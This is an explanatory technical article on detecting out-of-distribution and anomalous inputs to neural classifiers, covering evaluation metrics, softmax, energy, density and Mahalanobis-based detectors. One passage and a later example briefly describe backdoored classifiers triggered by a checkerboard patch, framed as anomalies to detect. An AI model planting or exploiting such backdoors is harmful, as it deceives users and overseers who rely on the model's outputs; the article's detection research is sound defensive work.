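# Detecting out-of-distribution and anomalous inputs by how a neural classifier treats them relative to other inputs

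## The detection task and what it means for a model to treat two inputs alike

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising which inputs to a trained machine-learning model are unlike the data it learned from. Neural classifiers need this check because they assign a label to every input. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that labels a selfie as a dish. The survey dates the term "OOD detection" to 2017. It also cites autonomous driving as a use where safety depends on the check, because a car should hand control to a human when it encounters a scene that was absent from its training data.

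One family of detectors keeps a set of examples known to be normal and checks whether the model processes a new input the way it processes those. The comparison can use the network's internal activations, the gradients of its output with respect to its weights, or how perturbing the weights changes its losses.

### From input to probabilities

A neural classifier is a chain of functions. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, write it as F(x) = g_L(… g_2(g_1(x)) …), where each layer g turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. For an image, x is the list of pixel values. The numbers an intermediate layer produces are its activations, and those from the last layer before the output are usually called features.

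A final step turns the features into logits, one real number per class. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability. That probability, called the softmax confidence, can also serve as a detection score. The class probabilities always add up to one, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to the input belonging to none of the classes.

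Training adjusts the numbers in the layers, called the weights w. We write f(x) for one number from the output, such as the largest logit. The parameter gradient ∇_w f(x) is a vector with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which f(x) changes when that weight changes slightly. For a toy model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (x₁, x₂). In a deep network, the gradient also depends on the activations throughout the layers, and it often has many millions of entries.

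### Kinds of unfamiliar input

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. For a classifier trained on it, a new truck photograph from the same source is an in-distribution (ID) input. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution, or lies outside the support of the training distribution, which is the region where the training density is above zero.

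An input can differ from the training data through semantic shift, where the model never learned its class, or covariate shift, where the class is familiar but its appearance has changed. For a model trained on trucks but not apples, a photograph of an apple shows semantic shift and a blurred photograph of a truck shows covariate shift. Yang and colleagues describe these shifts using the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y, with covariate shift changing only P(X) and semantic shift changing both P(Y) and P(X). *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift more strictly, requiring that the distribution of labels given the input also stay unchanged. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, so an input can show either or both. For example, a driving system trained only on daytime scenes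 without bicycles would face semantic shift from a bicycle by day, covariate shift from familiar objects at night, and both from a bicycle at night.

OOD data also differ in how far they are from the training data. For the CIFAR-10 model, a photograph of a bottle is near-OOD because it shows a single everyday object in the same style as the training images. A picture of a house number is far-OOD.

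Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, counts a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution because a good classifier should still recognise the dog. Yang and colleagues agree for most image classification but make exceptions for medical images and game-playing systems, where the user may want the model to refuse anything that departs from its training conditions. The right answer depends on what the user expects the model to handle, which a similarity score doesn't measure.

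Anomalous inputs include OOD inputs, adversarial inputs and inputs that trigger a hidden behaviour. An attacker might create an adversarial input by making small pixel changes to a truck photograph so that the model answers "bird". An attacker who tampers with the training data can also plant a backdoor, so that the model works normally until a certain pattern appears. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) give the example of a checkerboard patch that makes a model answer "airplane".

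### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

A detector gives each input a numerical score and flags the input if its score falls below a threshold. High scores here indicate normal inputs. (Zhang and colleagues use the opposite sign, which makes no real difference.) Operators commonly set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags only a small share of known normal inputs, such as 1%.

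Researchers often want to judge the score before picking a threshold. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Suppose three ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs score 0.7 and 0.3. The ID inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than both OOD inputs, while the one at 0.6 scores higher than only the OOD input at 0.3. The ID input therefore scores higher in five of the six possible ID-OOD pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.83. An uninformative score would have an AUROC of 0.5.

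FPR95 is measured at a single threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. In the example, accepting at least 95% of three inputs means accepting all three, so the threshold drops to 0.6. The detector then accepts the OOD input at 0.7 and rejects the one at 0.3, so FPR95 is 50%.

Published FPR@95 figures need careful reading because papers differ on which inputs count as "positive". Yang and colleagues treat normal inputs as positive in anomaly detection, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the same five scores, the detector must flag everything at or below 0.7 to catch both OOD inputs. That includes the ID input at 0.6, so FPR@95 is 33% instead of 50%. AUROC is the same under either convention.

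### Why no detector is best against everything

Both measures depend on the OOD inputs in the test, and nobody knows in advance which ones a deployed model will meet. Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, prove that without some assumption about them no detector can promise anything. Fix a detector and let A be the set of inputs that it flags. Write μ_id(A) for the probability that an ID input falls in A, and μ_ood(A) for the same probability for an OOD input. The detector errs when an ID input lands in A or an OOD input lands outside it. If the two kinds arrive equally often, its error rate is

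error = ½ [1 + μ_id(A) − μ_ood(A)].

A detector does better than guessing only if it flags a larger share of OOD inputs than of ID inputs, that is, if μ_ood(A) > μ_id(A). Because nothing restricts the OOD distribution, for any given detector there is one that fails this condition. For example, a detector that flags 5% of ID inputs is no better than guessing against any OOD distribution from which it flags 5% of inputs or fewer.

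The theorem shows little by itself, because it covers the case where the OOD and ID distributions are identical, and no one would expect a detector to separate those. The more interesting difficulty is what "best" would mean even if the OOD distribution were known. The ideal detector would then flag x wherever the OOD density exceeds the ID density. Whether it flagged a given photograph would depend on the choice of OOD distribution, although the classifier's answer for that photograph, right or wrong, would stay the same.

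Seleznova and colleagues therefore recast the task as support recovery. The detector must find the support of the ID distribution, accept every input inside it and flag every input outside it. This makes the problem well posed, because the same detector is optimal for every OOD distribution. It flags no ID inputs, so by the formula above it performs at chance only when the OOD distribution lies entirely inside the ID support.

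If OOD inputs are defined as those outside the support of the ID distribution, then no input would be OOD if the ID data followed a normal distribution, because its density is above zero everywhere. Seleznova and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the ID distribution as covering the inputs that the model can classify correctly. This fits the practical purpose, but it makes the boundary as hard to observe as the model's competence.

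OOD detection can be impossible to learn from examples even when the problem is well posed. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove several impossibility theorems but add that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practical settings. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) extends the negative results to cases where the ID and OOD supports do not overlap. It also gives algorithms that work under extra conditions, such as a gap of a fixed minimum width between the two supports, which is one way to make "far-OOD" precise. Every practical detector relies on some condition of this kind, stated or not.

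### Comparing an input with known examples

For detectors that work by comparison, the assumption is that ID inputs resemble one another in some respect in which OOD inputs do not resemble them. Seleznova and colleagues call such methods regularity-based. They contrast them with abnormality-based methods, softmax confidence among them, which look for signs of trouble in the model's response without measuring a distance to anything. The comparison methods share a common form:

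score(x) = Agg over z in R of k(x, z).

Here R is the reference set of known examples, called the trusted set when the model is known to process them normally. k(x, z) measures how similar the new input x is to the reference example z, and Agg reduces all these similarities to one number. Keenan and colleagues state their detector in this form.

The choice of Agg can change which inputs look anomalous. Suppose R holds equally many examples of ten classes, and a normal truck photograph has similarity 0.8 to the trucks and 0 to everything else, for a mean of 0.08. A strange input with similarity 0.1 to every example would have a mean of 0.1 and so look more normal than the truck. Keenan and colleagues found that, for image classification, averaging within each class and then taking the largest class average worked better than the plain mean. Under that rule the truck scores 0.8 and the strange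 input 0.1.

There are three main choices for k:

- With activations, k compares the feature vectors of x and z, by distance or by angle, so that two inputs are alike if the network represents them alike.
- With gradients, k is the inner product of the two parameter gradients, a quantity called the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which is large when the same small change of weights would move both outputs in the same direction.
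- With weight perturbations, k is the covariance of the two inputs' losses (the penalties for wrong or unsure answers) as the weights vary at random while the training loss stays low; Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, gave this measure its name.

Some detectors store a summary of R, such as the average gradient of each class, and compare x with the summary instead of with every example.

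All three choices aim to capture functional similarity, meaning how similarly a given trained model processes two inputs, which can differ from how alike the inputs look. If a truck photograph is stamped with the checkerboard in one corner, nearly every pixel matches the original, yet the backdoored model labels the original "truck" and the stamped copy "airplane". Comparing outputs would not distinguish the stamped truck from a real airplane, because both get the same label, even though the model relies on the checkerboard in one case and on wings in the other. Two real airplanes may differ in almost every pixel and still engage the same parts of the network. A good k would rate the real airplanes as similar to each other and the stamped truck as unlike them. Researchers can rarely check this directly because nobody can yet determine the full mechanism by which a large network reaches an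 answer, so each k remains a proxy.

### The OpenOOD benchmark

Comparisons between detectors mean little if each research group picks its own test data. OpenOOD is meant to provide a common standard. Version 1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, covers 40 methods and has four ID datasets, each with its own near-OOD and far-OOD test sets.

| ID dataset | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|
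| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes of small photographs. ImageNet-1K has a thousand classes and 1.2 million training images, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of it. MNIST and SVHN contain digits, and Places365 contains scenes. The OOD sets for CIFAR-10 exclude 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 to keep out ID classes.

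The criterion for "near" and "far" varies between OpenOOD's versions and datasets. In the first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD sets differed from the ID data only in their classes, while far-OOD sets also had an obviously different style. Version 1.5 still uses image content to sort the OOD sets for the CIFAR datasets. That criterion is ambiguous for ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its OOD sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Detectors' lower accuracy on near-OOD data for ImageNet is therefore partly a result of how the sets were sorted.

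Most detectors that compare an input with known examples belong to the group that OpenOOD calls post-hoc. A post-hoc method adds only a scoring function to a trained classifier, by default one trained with the standard cross-entropy loss. It cannot retrain the network or add OOD images to its training. It can use ID data, for example to measure the distance from a new input to its nearest neighbours among ID examples. It can also tune its settings on a validation set of ID and OOD images, provided the OOD classes do not appear in the test. Earlier work often tuned on the test images, which inflates the results. For CIFAR, the OOD validation images come from 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet, which also supplies one of the near-OOD test sets. This is still generous, because a deployed system may have no comparable sample of the OOD inputs it will receive.

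Zhang and colleagues report near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC separately, each averaged over the test sets in its group, and find that no method is best on every dataset. For the two ImageNet datasets, they add a "full-spectrum" test that includes covariate-shifted images in the ID data. These images come from ImageNet-C, which has noise, blur and other corruptions; ImageNet-R, which has changes of style; and ImageNet-V2, which is a new sample of the same classes. Because these images count as normal in the test, a detector that flags them scores lower.

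## Softmax confidence and density models as detectors

Softmax confidence and density models are the usual alternatives to comparing an input with known examples. A softmax detector takes its score from the classifier's output. A density-based detector fits a separate probability model to the training inputs and flags new inputs that have low density under that model.

### Maximum softmax probability

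Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed softmax confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability, as a detection score. Taken at face value, the confidence values were discouraging, since their MNIST digit classifier gave random noise a mean confidence of 91%. This happens partly because the exponential in the softmax turns modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

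The detector still works, with an AUROC of 0.90, because it only needs real digits to score higher than noise. A CIFAR-10 classifier gave photographs of scenes a mean confidence of 72%, and the AUROC was 0.95. Results were worse when the OOD data resembled the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUROC was 0.80 for separating newspaper words from tweets, but only 0.61 for separating them from weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire.

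Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still called the score a general baseline that was hard to beat. The ranking depends on having enough training data. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained digit classifiers on 500 images and scored inputs by softmax entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes. The AUROC was 0.52, about chance, against pictures of clothing. It was 0.15 against handwritten characters from other alphabets, which means the classifier was usually more confident about the unfamiliar characters than about digits. A Bayesian network, which averages its predictions over many sampled settings of the weights, reached 0.83 against the clothing and 0.99 against the characters with the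 corresponding score.

### Temperature and input perturbation

ODIN, a detector by Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, makes two changes to softmax confidence. It first divides every logit f_i(x) by a temperature T:

S(x; T) = max over i of exp(f_i(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T).

Raising the temperature T flattens the probabilities and can change which of two inputs scores higher. Suppose that for a photograph of a dog the "dog" logit is 3 above "cat" and 12 above "truck", while for an OOD picture the top logit is 5 above both others. At T = 1 the confidences are 0.953 for the dog and 0.987 for the OOD picture, so the OOD picture scores higher. At T = 1000 they are 0.3350 and 0.3344, so the dog scores higher. At low temperature the score depends mostly on the gap between the top two logits, whereas at high temperature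 it depends only on the average gap, which is 7.5 for the dog and 5 for the OOD picture. Liang and colleagues observed this pattern in real networks. A known image tends to have widely spread lower logits, probably because some of the training classes resemble it and others don't. The benefit of raising T levelled off above about 100.

ODIN then nudges every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the confidence. If ε is small, the result is approximately

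log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε ‖∇_x log S(x; T)‖₁,

where x̃ is the altered image and the last factor adds up the absolute sensitivities of the log-confidence to each pixel. (This gradient is with respect to the input, unlike the parameter gradient in the neural tangent kernel.) Among images with equal confidence, ID images tend to have the larger gradients, so the nudge raises their scores more.

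For one network trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN cut FPR95 against cropped Tiny ImageNet images from 34.7% to 4.3%. Liang and colleagues tuned T and ε on 1,000 held-out images from each OOD test dataset. A deployed system could not do this, although they report that the choice of tuning images made little difference. ODIN helped far less with near-OOD data. When they trained a network on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and tested it on the other 20, FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

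### The energy score

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The logits (6, 1, 0) and (16, 11, 10) therefore give the same confidence, 0.991, and no temperature can separate them. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced confidence with the log-sum-exp of the logits:

LSE(x) = log Σ_i exp(f_i(x)).

This is about 6.0 for the first set of logits and 16.0 for the second. The energy of an input is −LSE(x), so low energy indicates a normal input. The two scores are closely related, since

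log(softmax confidence) = (largest logit) − LSE(x).

Softmax normalization removes the overall level of the logits, which tends to be higher for in-distribution inputs. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a classifier labelled a CIFAR-10 photograph with confidence 1.00 and an SVHN house number with confidence 0.99, but the log-sum-exp values were 11.19 for the photograph and 7.11 for the house number.

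Liu and colleagues also argue that the energy score is aligned with the density of the data, because training lowers the energy of the training examples. Training tends to do this, but the loss does not enforce it, because the standard cross-entropy loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding the same number to all of an input's logits shifts the energy by that amount but leaves the loss unchanged. How well energy separates ID from OOD inputs therefore has to be tested empirically. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the energy score lowered average FPR95 from 51% to 33%, but AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919 on average and fell for two of the six OOD sets.

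Fine-tuning the classifier to give low energy to ID images and high energy to a large collection of other images can widen the energy gap between ID and OOD images. This requires OOD training data, so the method is no longer post-hoc. A more recent detector, *TriScore* (2026), keeps the classifier fixed and corrects for some classes having larger logits than others across all ID data. It subtracts each class's average ID logit before computing the energy.

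### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that ReLU networks, a common type, become arbitrarily confident on inputs of extreme size. A ReLU network applies the function max(0, t) to its intermediate values, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant.

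Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor α. The point αx crosses from region to region, but the regions are finite in number and convex, so beyond some value of α it stays in one of them for good. From there on, the logit of class k is

f_k(αx) = α (v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k and a_k are fixed. The gap between the top class and every other class grows in proportion to α, and the confidence approaches 1. If two classes have slopes v_k · x of 2 and 1 and no constants, the confidence is 0.73 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 10. The result holds for almost every x as long as no two classes have identical v_k within a region.

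Dividing the logits by a temperature only delays the effect. The energy score has a similar problem because log-sum-exp grows without limit whenever the largest slope is positive.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, and Hein and colleagues tested whether the same method could still produce overconfident answers. They scaled up random noise until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence, which required a median scaling factor of 8.1 for CIFAR-10. They then moved the pixels back into the valid range, and each of four ordinary classifiers still gave over 98% of the resulting images confidence above 95%. Searching near noise images for the most confident answer was more damaging, raising the CIFAR-10 classifier's mean confidence to 1.000 and lowering the AUROC to 0.035.

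Their remedy was to train the classifier to give uniform probabilities to noise, including the worst case near each noise image. This raised the AUROC from 0.035 to 0.999 on the searched-for noise and from 0.850 to 0.981 on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, which is near-OOD for a CIFAR-10 model, the AUROC barely changed, from 0.856 to 0.852. They also proved that radial basis function networks don't have the problem. The logits of these networks are weighted sums of terms that shrink as the input moves away from each training example. Every logit therefore approaches zero when the input is far from all the examples, and the probabilities become equal.

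### Why confidence still separates most benchmark images

Softmax confidence does surprisingly well on benchmarks, given how badly it fails far from the data. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, found that it had AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.99 in earlier work, and that purpose-built uncertainty methods typically added only 0.01 to 0.05. They attribute this to how the last layer processes unfamiliar images.

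Write z for the feature vector and w_i for the final-layer weights of class i. The logit of class i is then ‖w_i‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_i, where θ_i is the angle between z and w_i. A deep network acts as a filter for features that distinguish its training classes. An OOD image usually contains fewer of them, which makes z shorter, and contains them in unusual combinations, which makes z point less directly at any one class. Pearce and colleagues combine the two effects in an idealised formula for K classes, assuming that the class directions are evenly spread:

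confidence = 1 / [1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖z‖ (1/(K − 1) + cos θ))],

where θ is the angle to the closest class. With ten classes, a feature length of 10 and a cosine of 0.9, the confidence is 0.9996. Halving the length reduces it to 0.95, and lowering the cosine to 0.5 as well reduces it to 0.70.

The even spread of the final-layer weights helps detection. Pearce and colleagues fixed these weights in several arrangements and trained the rest of a digit classifier. Accuracy stayed near 99.5% in every case, but only the evenly spread weights and the normally trained ones gave high AUROCs. To test the filtering effect, they gave another digit classifier 100 million random black-and-white images. The images it classified with the highest confidence contained recognisable fragments of digits.

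These results are compatible with the theorem on ReLU networks. In a two-dimensional plot, the obvious way to move far from the data is to magnify an input, which lengthens z. An unrelated photograph with ordinary pixel values does not lengthen z in this way.

Pearce and colleagues also estimated what causes the remaining errors. They trained a network on each of five image datasets and used the other four as OOD data. On average, AUROC fell by 0.042 because OOD features landed in high-confidence regions or because confidence also falls for ambiguous ID images. It fell by a further 0.074 because OOD and training images had overlapping features. To separate these losses, they fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the features and attributed its errors to overlap, so a poor fit would exaggerate the loss from overlap. Overlap would also limit any method that compares inputs using only their final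 features. Pre-training on ImageNet nearly eliminated the overlap, although the datasets in that test were very different from one another, such as satellite images and flowers.

### Density models and the likelihood paradox

A classifier models p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, but doesn't explicitly model which inputs are common. A density model does, by estimating p(x). Where p(x) is low, the classifier probably saw too few training examples, so its answers deserve less trust. This idea goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Bishop, and deep generative models later made it possible to estimate densities for images.

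One such model is Glow, a normalizing flow. It uses an invertible network to turn an image x into a vector z of the same size whose entries should follow a standard normal distribution. The log-density of the image is

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|.

The second term corrects for how much the network stretches or shrinks the space around x. Training adjusts the network to maximise the average log-density of the training images.

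Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that the resulting densities can be higher for out-of-distribution images than for in-distribution ones. The figures below are in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of values in the image, so lower figures mean higher density.

| Glow's training data | ID test images | OOD test images |
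|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | SVHN: 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | MNIST: 1.833 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a difference of about 1.075 bits per value means that house-number images had an average log-density about 3,300 bits higher. The histograms showed a shift in the whole SVHN set, so the difference was not caused by a few outliers. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites an AUROC of 0.064 for this pair from a later study.

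Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same reversal when they trained Glow on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and tested it on SVHN. A model trained on ImageNet gave higher density to SVHN than to ImageNet images and, by a smaller margin, did the same for both CIFAR datasets. Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, behaved similarly on the pairs in the table. Reversing the score would not fix the detector, because Glow trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 higher density than SVHN.

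### Explanations and repairs

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the stretching term in Glow. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, log p(z) was slightly lower for SVHN, as it should be, but the stretching term was high enough to give SVHN the higher likelihood overall. They then trained a version in which this term is the same for every input, and SVHN still received the higher likelihood. They attribute this to the location and variance of the two datasets together with the curvature of the model's log-density.

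A single normal distribution shows how variance can have this effect. Suppose a model with mean 0 and variance σ² fits its training data exactly, and other data have mean 0 and variance s². Their average log-density under the model is

−½ log(2πσ²) − s²/(2σ²).

This increases as s² shrinks, so data bunched more tightly around the same centre will have a higher average density than the training data. Swapping the roles of the two datasets reverses the inequality, which would produce the same kind of asymmetry as the one between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

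The density of a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions is highest at the origin, yet nearly all random draws lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 units away from it. In a second paper, from 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the detection failures to this mismatch between the typical set, where samples fall, and the high-density region, where OOD inputs can lie. A detector could therefore flag densities that are too high as well as those that are too low. That should catch house numbers under a CIFAR-10 model, but it would be less useful where the densities of in-distribution and OOD inputs overlap heavily.

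A further difficulty is that density depends on the choice of coordinates. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, so that its density is 1 everywhere, and record y = x² instead. No information is lost, because x = √y. But the density of y is 1/(2√y), which is 50 at x = 0.01 and 0.5 at x = 1. A detector that flags densities below 0.6 would flag nothing using the density of x, but would flag every x above about 0.83 using the density of y. According to Kim and colleagues, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) showed that likelihood-based detection can fail for this reason even with a perfect model.

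Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attributed the paradox to errors in the estimated density, which more accurate training could in principle reduce. Le Lan and Dinh's result means that accuracy alone cannot guarantee detection, because density depends on the choice of coordinates. The two claims are compatible, since estimation error could still explain the SVHN result.

The geometric account starts from the fact that density is probability per unit of volume, so a thin enough region can have very high density and still contain almost no probability. Kamkari and colleagues (2024) measured an image's simplicity by its local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data can vary around it. Their detector applies one threshold to this dimension and another to the likelihood. Serrà and colleagues (2020) had earlier measured complexity by an image's compressed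 size, for example as a PNG file. They showed that simple images receive higher likelihoods, and they combined complexity with likelihood in one score.

Ren and colleagues (2019) instead took the ratio of likelihoods from two models, one of the meaningful content and one of the background. Kirichenko and colleagues (2020) argued that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels at the expense of what the image depicts, so they changed the flow's architecture. Kim and Yoon (2026) reduced the reversals by using semantic similarity signals from a pre-trained encoder. Many of these repairs no longer rely on density alone, though that was the approach's original attraction.

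### Tabular data

The paradox has mostly been found in raw images. Kim and colleagues compared a normalizing flow with 13 other detectors on the 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, an anomaly-detection benchmark. They trained each detector on half of the normal rows and tested it on the other half and all the anomalies. Thresholding the flow's likelihood gave the highest mean AUROC, 0.858, and the next best method scored 0.836. They chose each method's settings to maximise its average AUROC on these same datasets, so the absolute scores are probably too high for all the methods.

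Kim and colleagues conclude that the paradox is rare in tables, but this partly reflects how they define it. To exclude datasets that are hard for every detector, they count a case only if a large enough share of the other detectors beat the flow, and every one that does must win by more than a set margin. On the "yeast" dataset, the flow's AUROC was below 0.5, so anomalies usually received higher likelihoods than normal inputs. They don't count it because only 7 of the 13 detectors did better, one of them by just 0.0002, and most of the 13 were also below 0.5. But the same rule excludes a dataset if a single detector narrowly beats the flow, even if all the others beat it by a wide margin. The flow's high average is therefore better evidence for using likelihood on tables than the count of paradoxical cases.

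Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from images to dimension and correlation. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, and these are usually less correlated than neighbouring pixels. Kim and colleagues make an exception for unusual tables such as genomic data, which can have many strongly correlated columns.

They also fitted flows to embeddings, which are feature vectors computed from images and texts. Likelihood outperformed six other deep detectors on eight of nine embedding datasets, with an AUROC of 0.953 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.584 on SVHN. On the ninth dataset, film reviews, it did no better than chance.

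## Comparing inputs by their internal activations

A classifier's features represent an image as a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, which training has shaped to distinguish the classes. A detector can fit a density model to these features instead of to raw pixels, or measure distances between them. Either way, it runs the trained network on the reference examples and stores their features or a summary of them. To check a new input, it runs the network once and compares the input's features with what it stored.

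### Mahalanobis distance to the class means

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) scores an input by the Mahalanobis distance from its features to the nearest class average. This distance measures a deviation relative to how much normal features vary in that direction. Euclidean distance would also give a score, but it treats every direction alike, even though features vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others.

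Write φ(x) for the feature vector of input x. From N training examples, N_c of them in class c, the detector stores the mean μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix S that all classes share:

μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ_{i in class c} φ(x_i)

S = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_{i in class c} (φ(x_i) − μ_c)(φ(x_i) − μ_c)ᵀ.

For a new input it computes the squared distance to every class mean and takes the smallest:

d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

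score(x) = −min over c of d_c(x).

Suppose the features have two uncorrelated entries, with variance 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. An input 3 units from a class mean along the first axis has d = 9/4 = 2.25. An input 2 units away along the second axis has d = 4/0.25 = 16, so it looks far more anomalous even though it is closer in Euclidean distance.

This score also measures log-density. If the features of class c follow a normal distribution with mean μ_c and covariance S, then log p(φ(x) | c) equals −½ d_c(x) plus a constant that is the same for every class. A large distance to the closest class therefore means a low density under that class. A Gaussian on features is both a density model and a similarity measure, with the class means replacing the reference set. It also avoids part of the coordinate problem that affects pixel densities, because S changes with the features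 under an invertible linear change and d_c stays the same. A nonlinear change can still reorder the scores.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian by its link to the softmax. Expanding the distance gives

−½ d_c(x) = μ_cᵀS⁻¹φ(x) − ½ μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c − ½ φ(x)ᵀS⁻¹φ(x).

The last term doesn't depend on the class, so it cancels in the softmax. The rest is linear in φ(x), which is the form of a classifier's last layer. The Mahalanobis distance keeps the cancelled term, which reflects how far the features lie from the origin.

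Gaussian features with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier, but an accurate softmax classifier need not have Gaussian features. As evidence for the Gaussian assumption, Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the smallest d_c and matched the softmax's accuracy on three datasets. This shows that the class means are well placed, but gives little information about the shape of the distribution far from them, where the detector has to work.

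Two additions accounted for much of the method's performance in the experiments. One nudges every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, as ODIN does for softmax confidence. The other computes a separate Mahalanobis score at each of several layers and takes a weighted sum. The results below are for a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN as the OOD data.

| Version of the detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
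|---|---|---|
| Distance at the last layer only | 45.5% | 0.939 |
| With input perturbation | 7.7% | 0.983 |
| With several layers | 8.6% | 0.984 |
| With both | 3.6% | 0.991 |

The plain distance failed to flag more house-number images than ODIN, whose FPR95 was 13.5%. The layer weights come from a logistic regression fitted to examples of both normal and abnormal inputs, although Lee and colleagues report that they could tune the method on in-distribution data alone without losing performance. Later work mostly uses only the features just before the logits.

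### Why normalising the features helps

On ImageNet, the plain distance works well for some networks and badly for others of similar accuracy. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports that, when tested against NINCO, a Vision Transformer with 84.5% accuracy had an FPR95 of 31.3%, while a SwinV2 transformer with 87.1% accuracy had an FPR95 of 58.2%.

They traced the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. If the features of a class followed the fitted normal distribution, their lengths would cluster tightly around √(tr(S) + ‖μ_c‖²), because random deviations largely average out over a thousand or so dimensions. Random draws from the distributions fitted to SwinV2 did cluster this way, but the lengths of the real features varied far more, both within and between classes. Features of the better-behaved Vision Transformer roughly matched the prediction.

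Uneven feature lengths matter because the classes share one covariance matrix. Suppose class A has features around (10, 0, 0) and class B has features around (0, 2, 0), with equally many examples of each. Along the third axis, A has a standard deviation of 2 and B has one of 0.4, so both spread in proportion to their length. The shared variance along that axis is (4 + 0.16)/2 = 2.08, a standard deviation of 1.44. An ordinary A input at (10, 0, 3) is 2.1 shared standard deviations from A's mean. An OOD input at (0, 2, 1.5) is almost four of B's own standard deviations from B's mean but only 1.0 shared standard deviations from it, so the detector ranks it as more normal than the A input.

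Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before estimating the means and the covariance, and does the same to each new input:

φ̂(x) = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖.

In the example, both classes now have a standard deviation of about 0.2 along the third axis. The third coordinate is 0.29 (1.4 standard deviations) for the A input and 0.6 (3 standard deviations) for the OOD input, so the OOD input now correctly ranks as more anomalous.

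SwinV2 showed the same pattern. Before normalisation, inputs with short features received normal-looking scores whether they were ID or OOD, and shortening the features of OOD inputs made those inputs harder to detect. After normalisation, a measure of how much individual class variances differed from the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12, and FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%.

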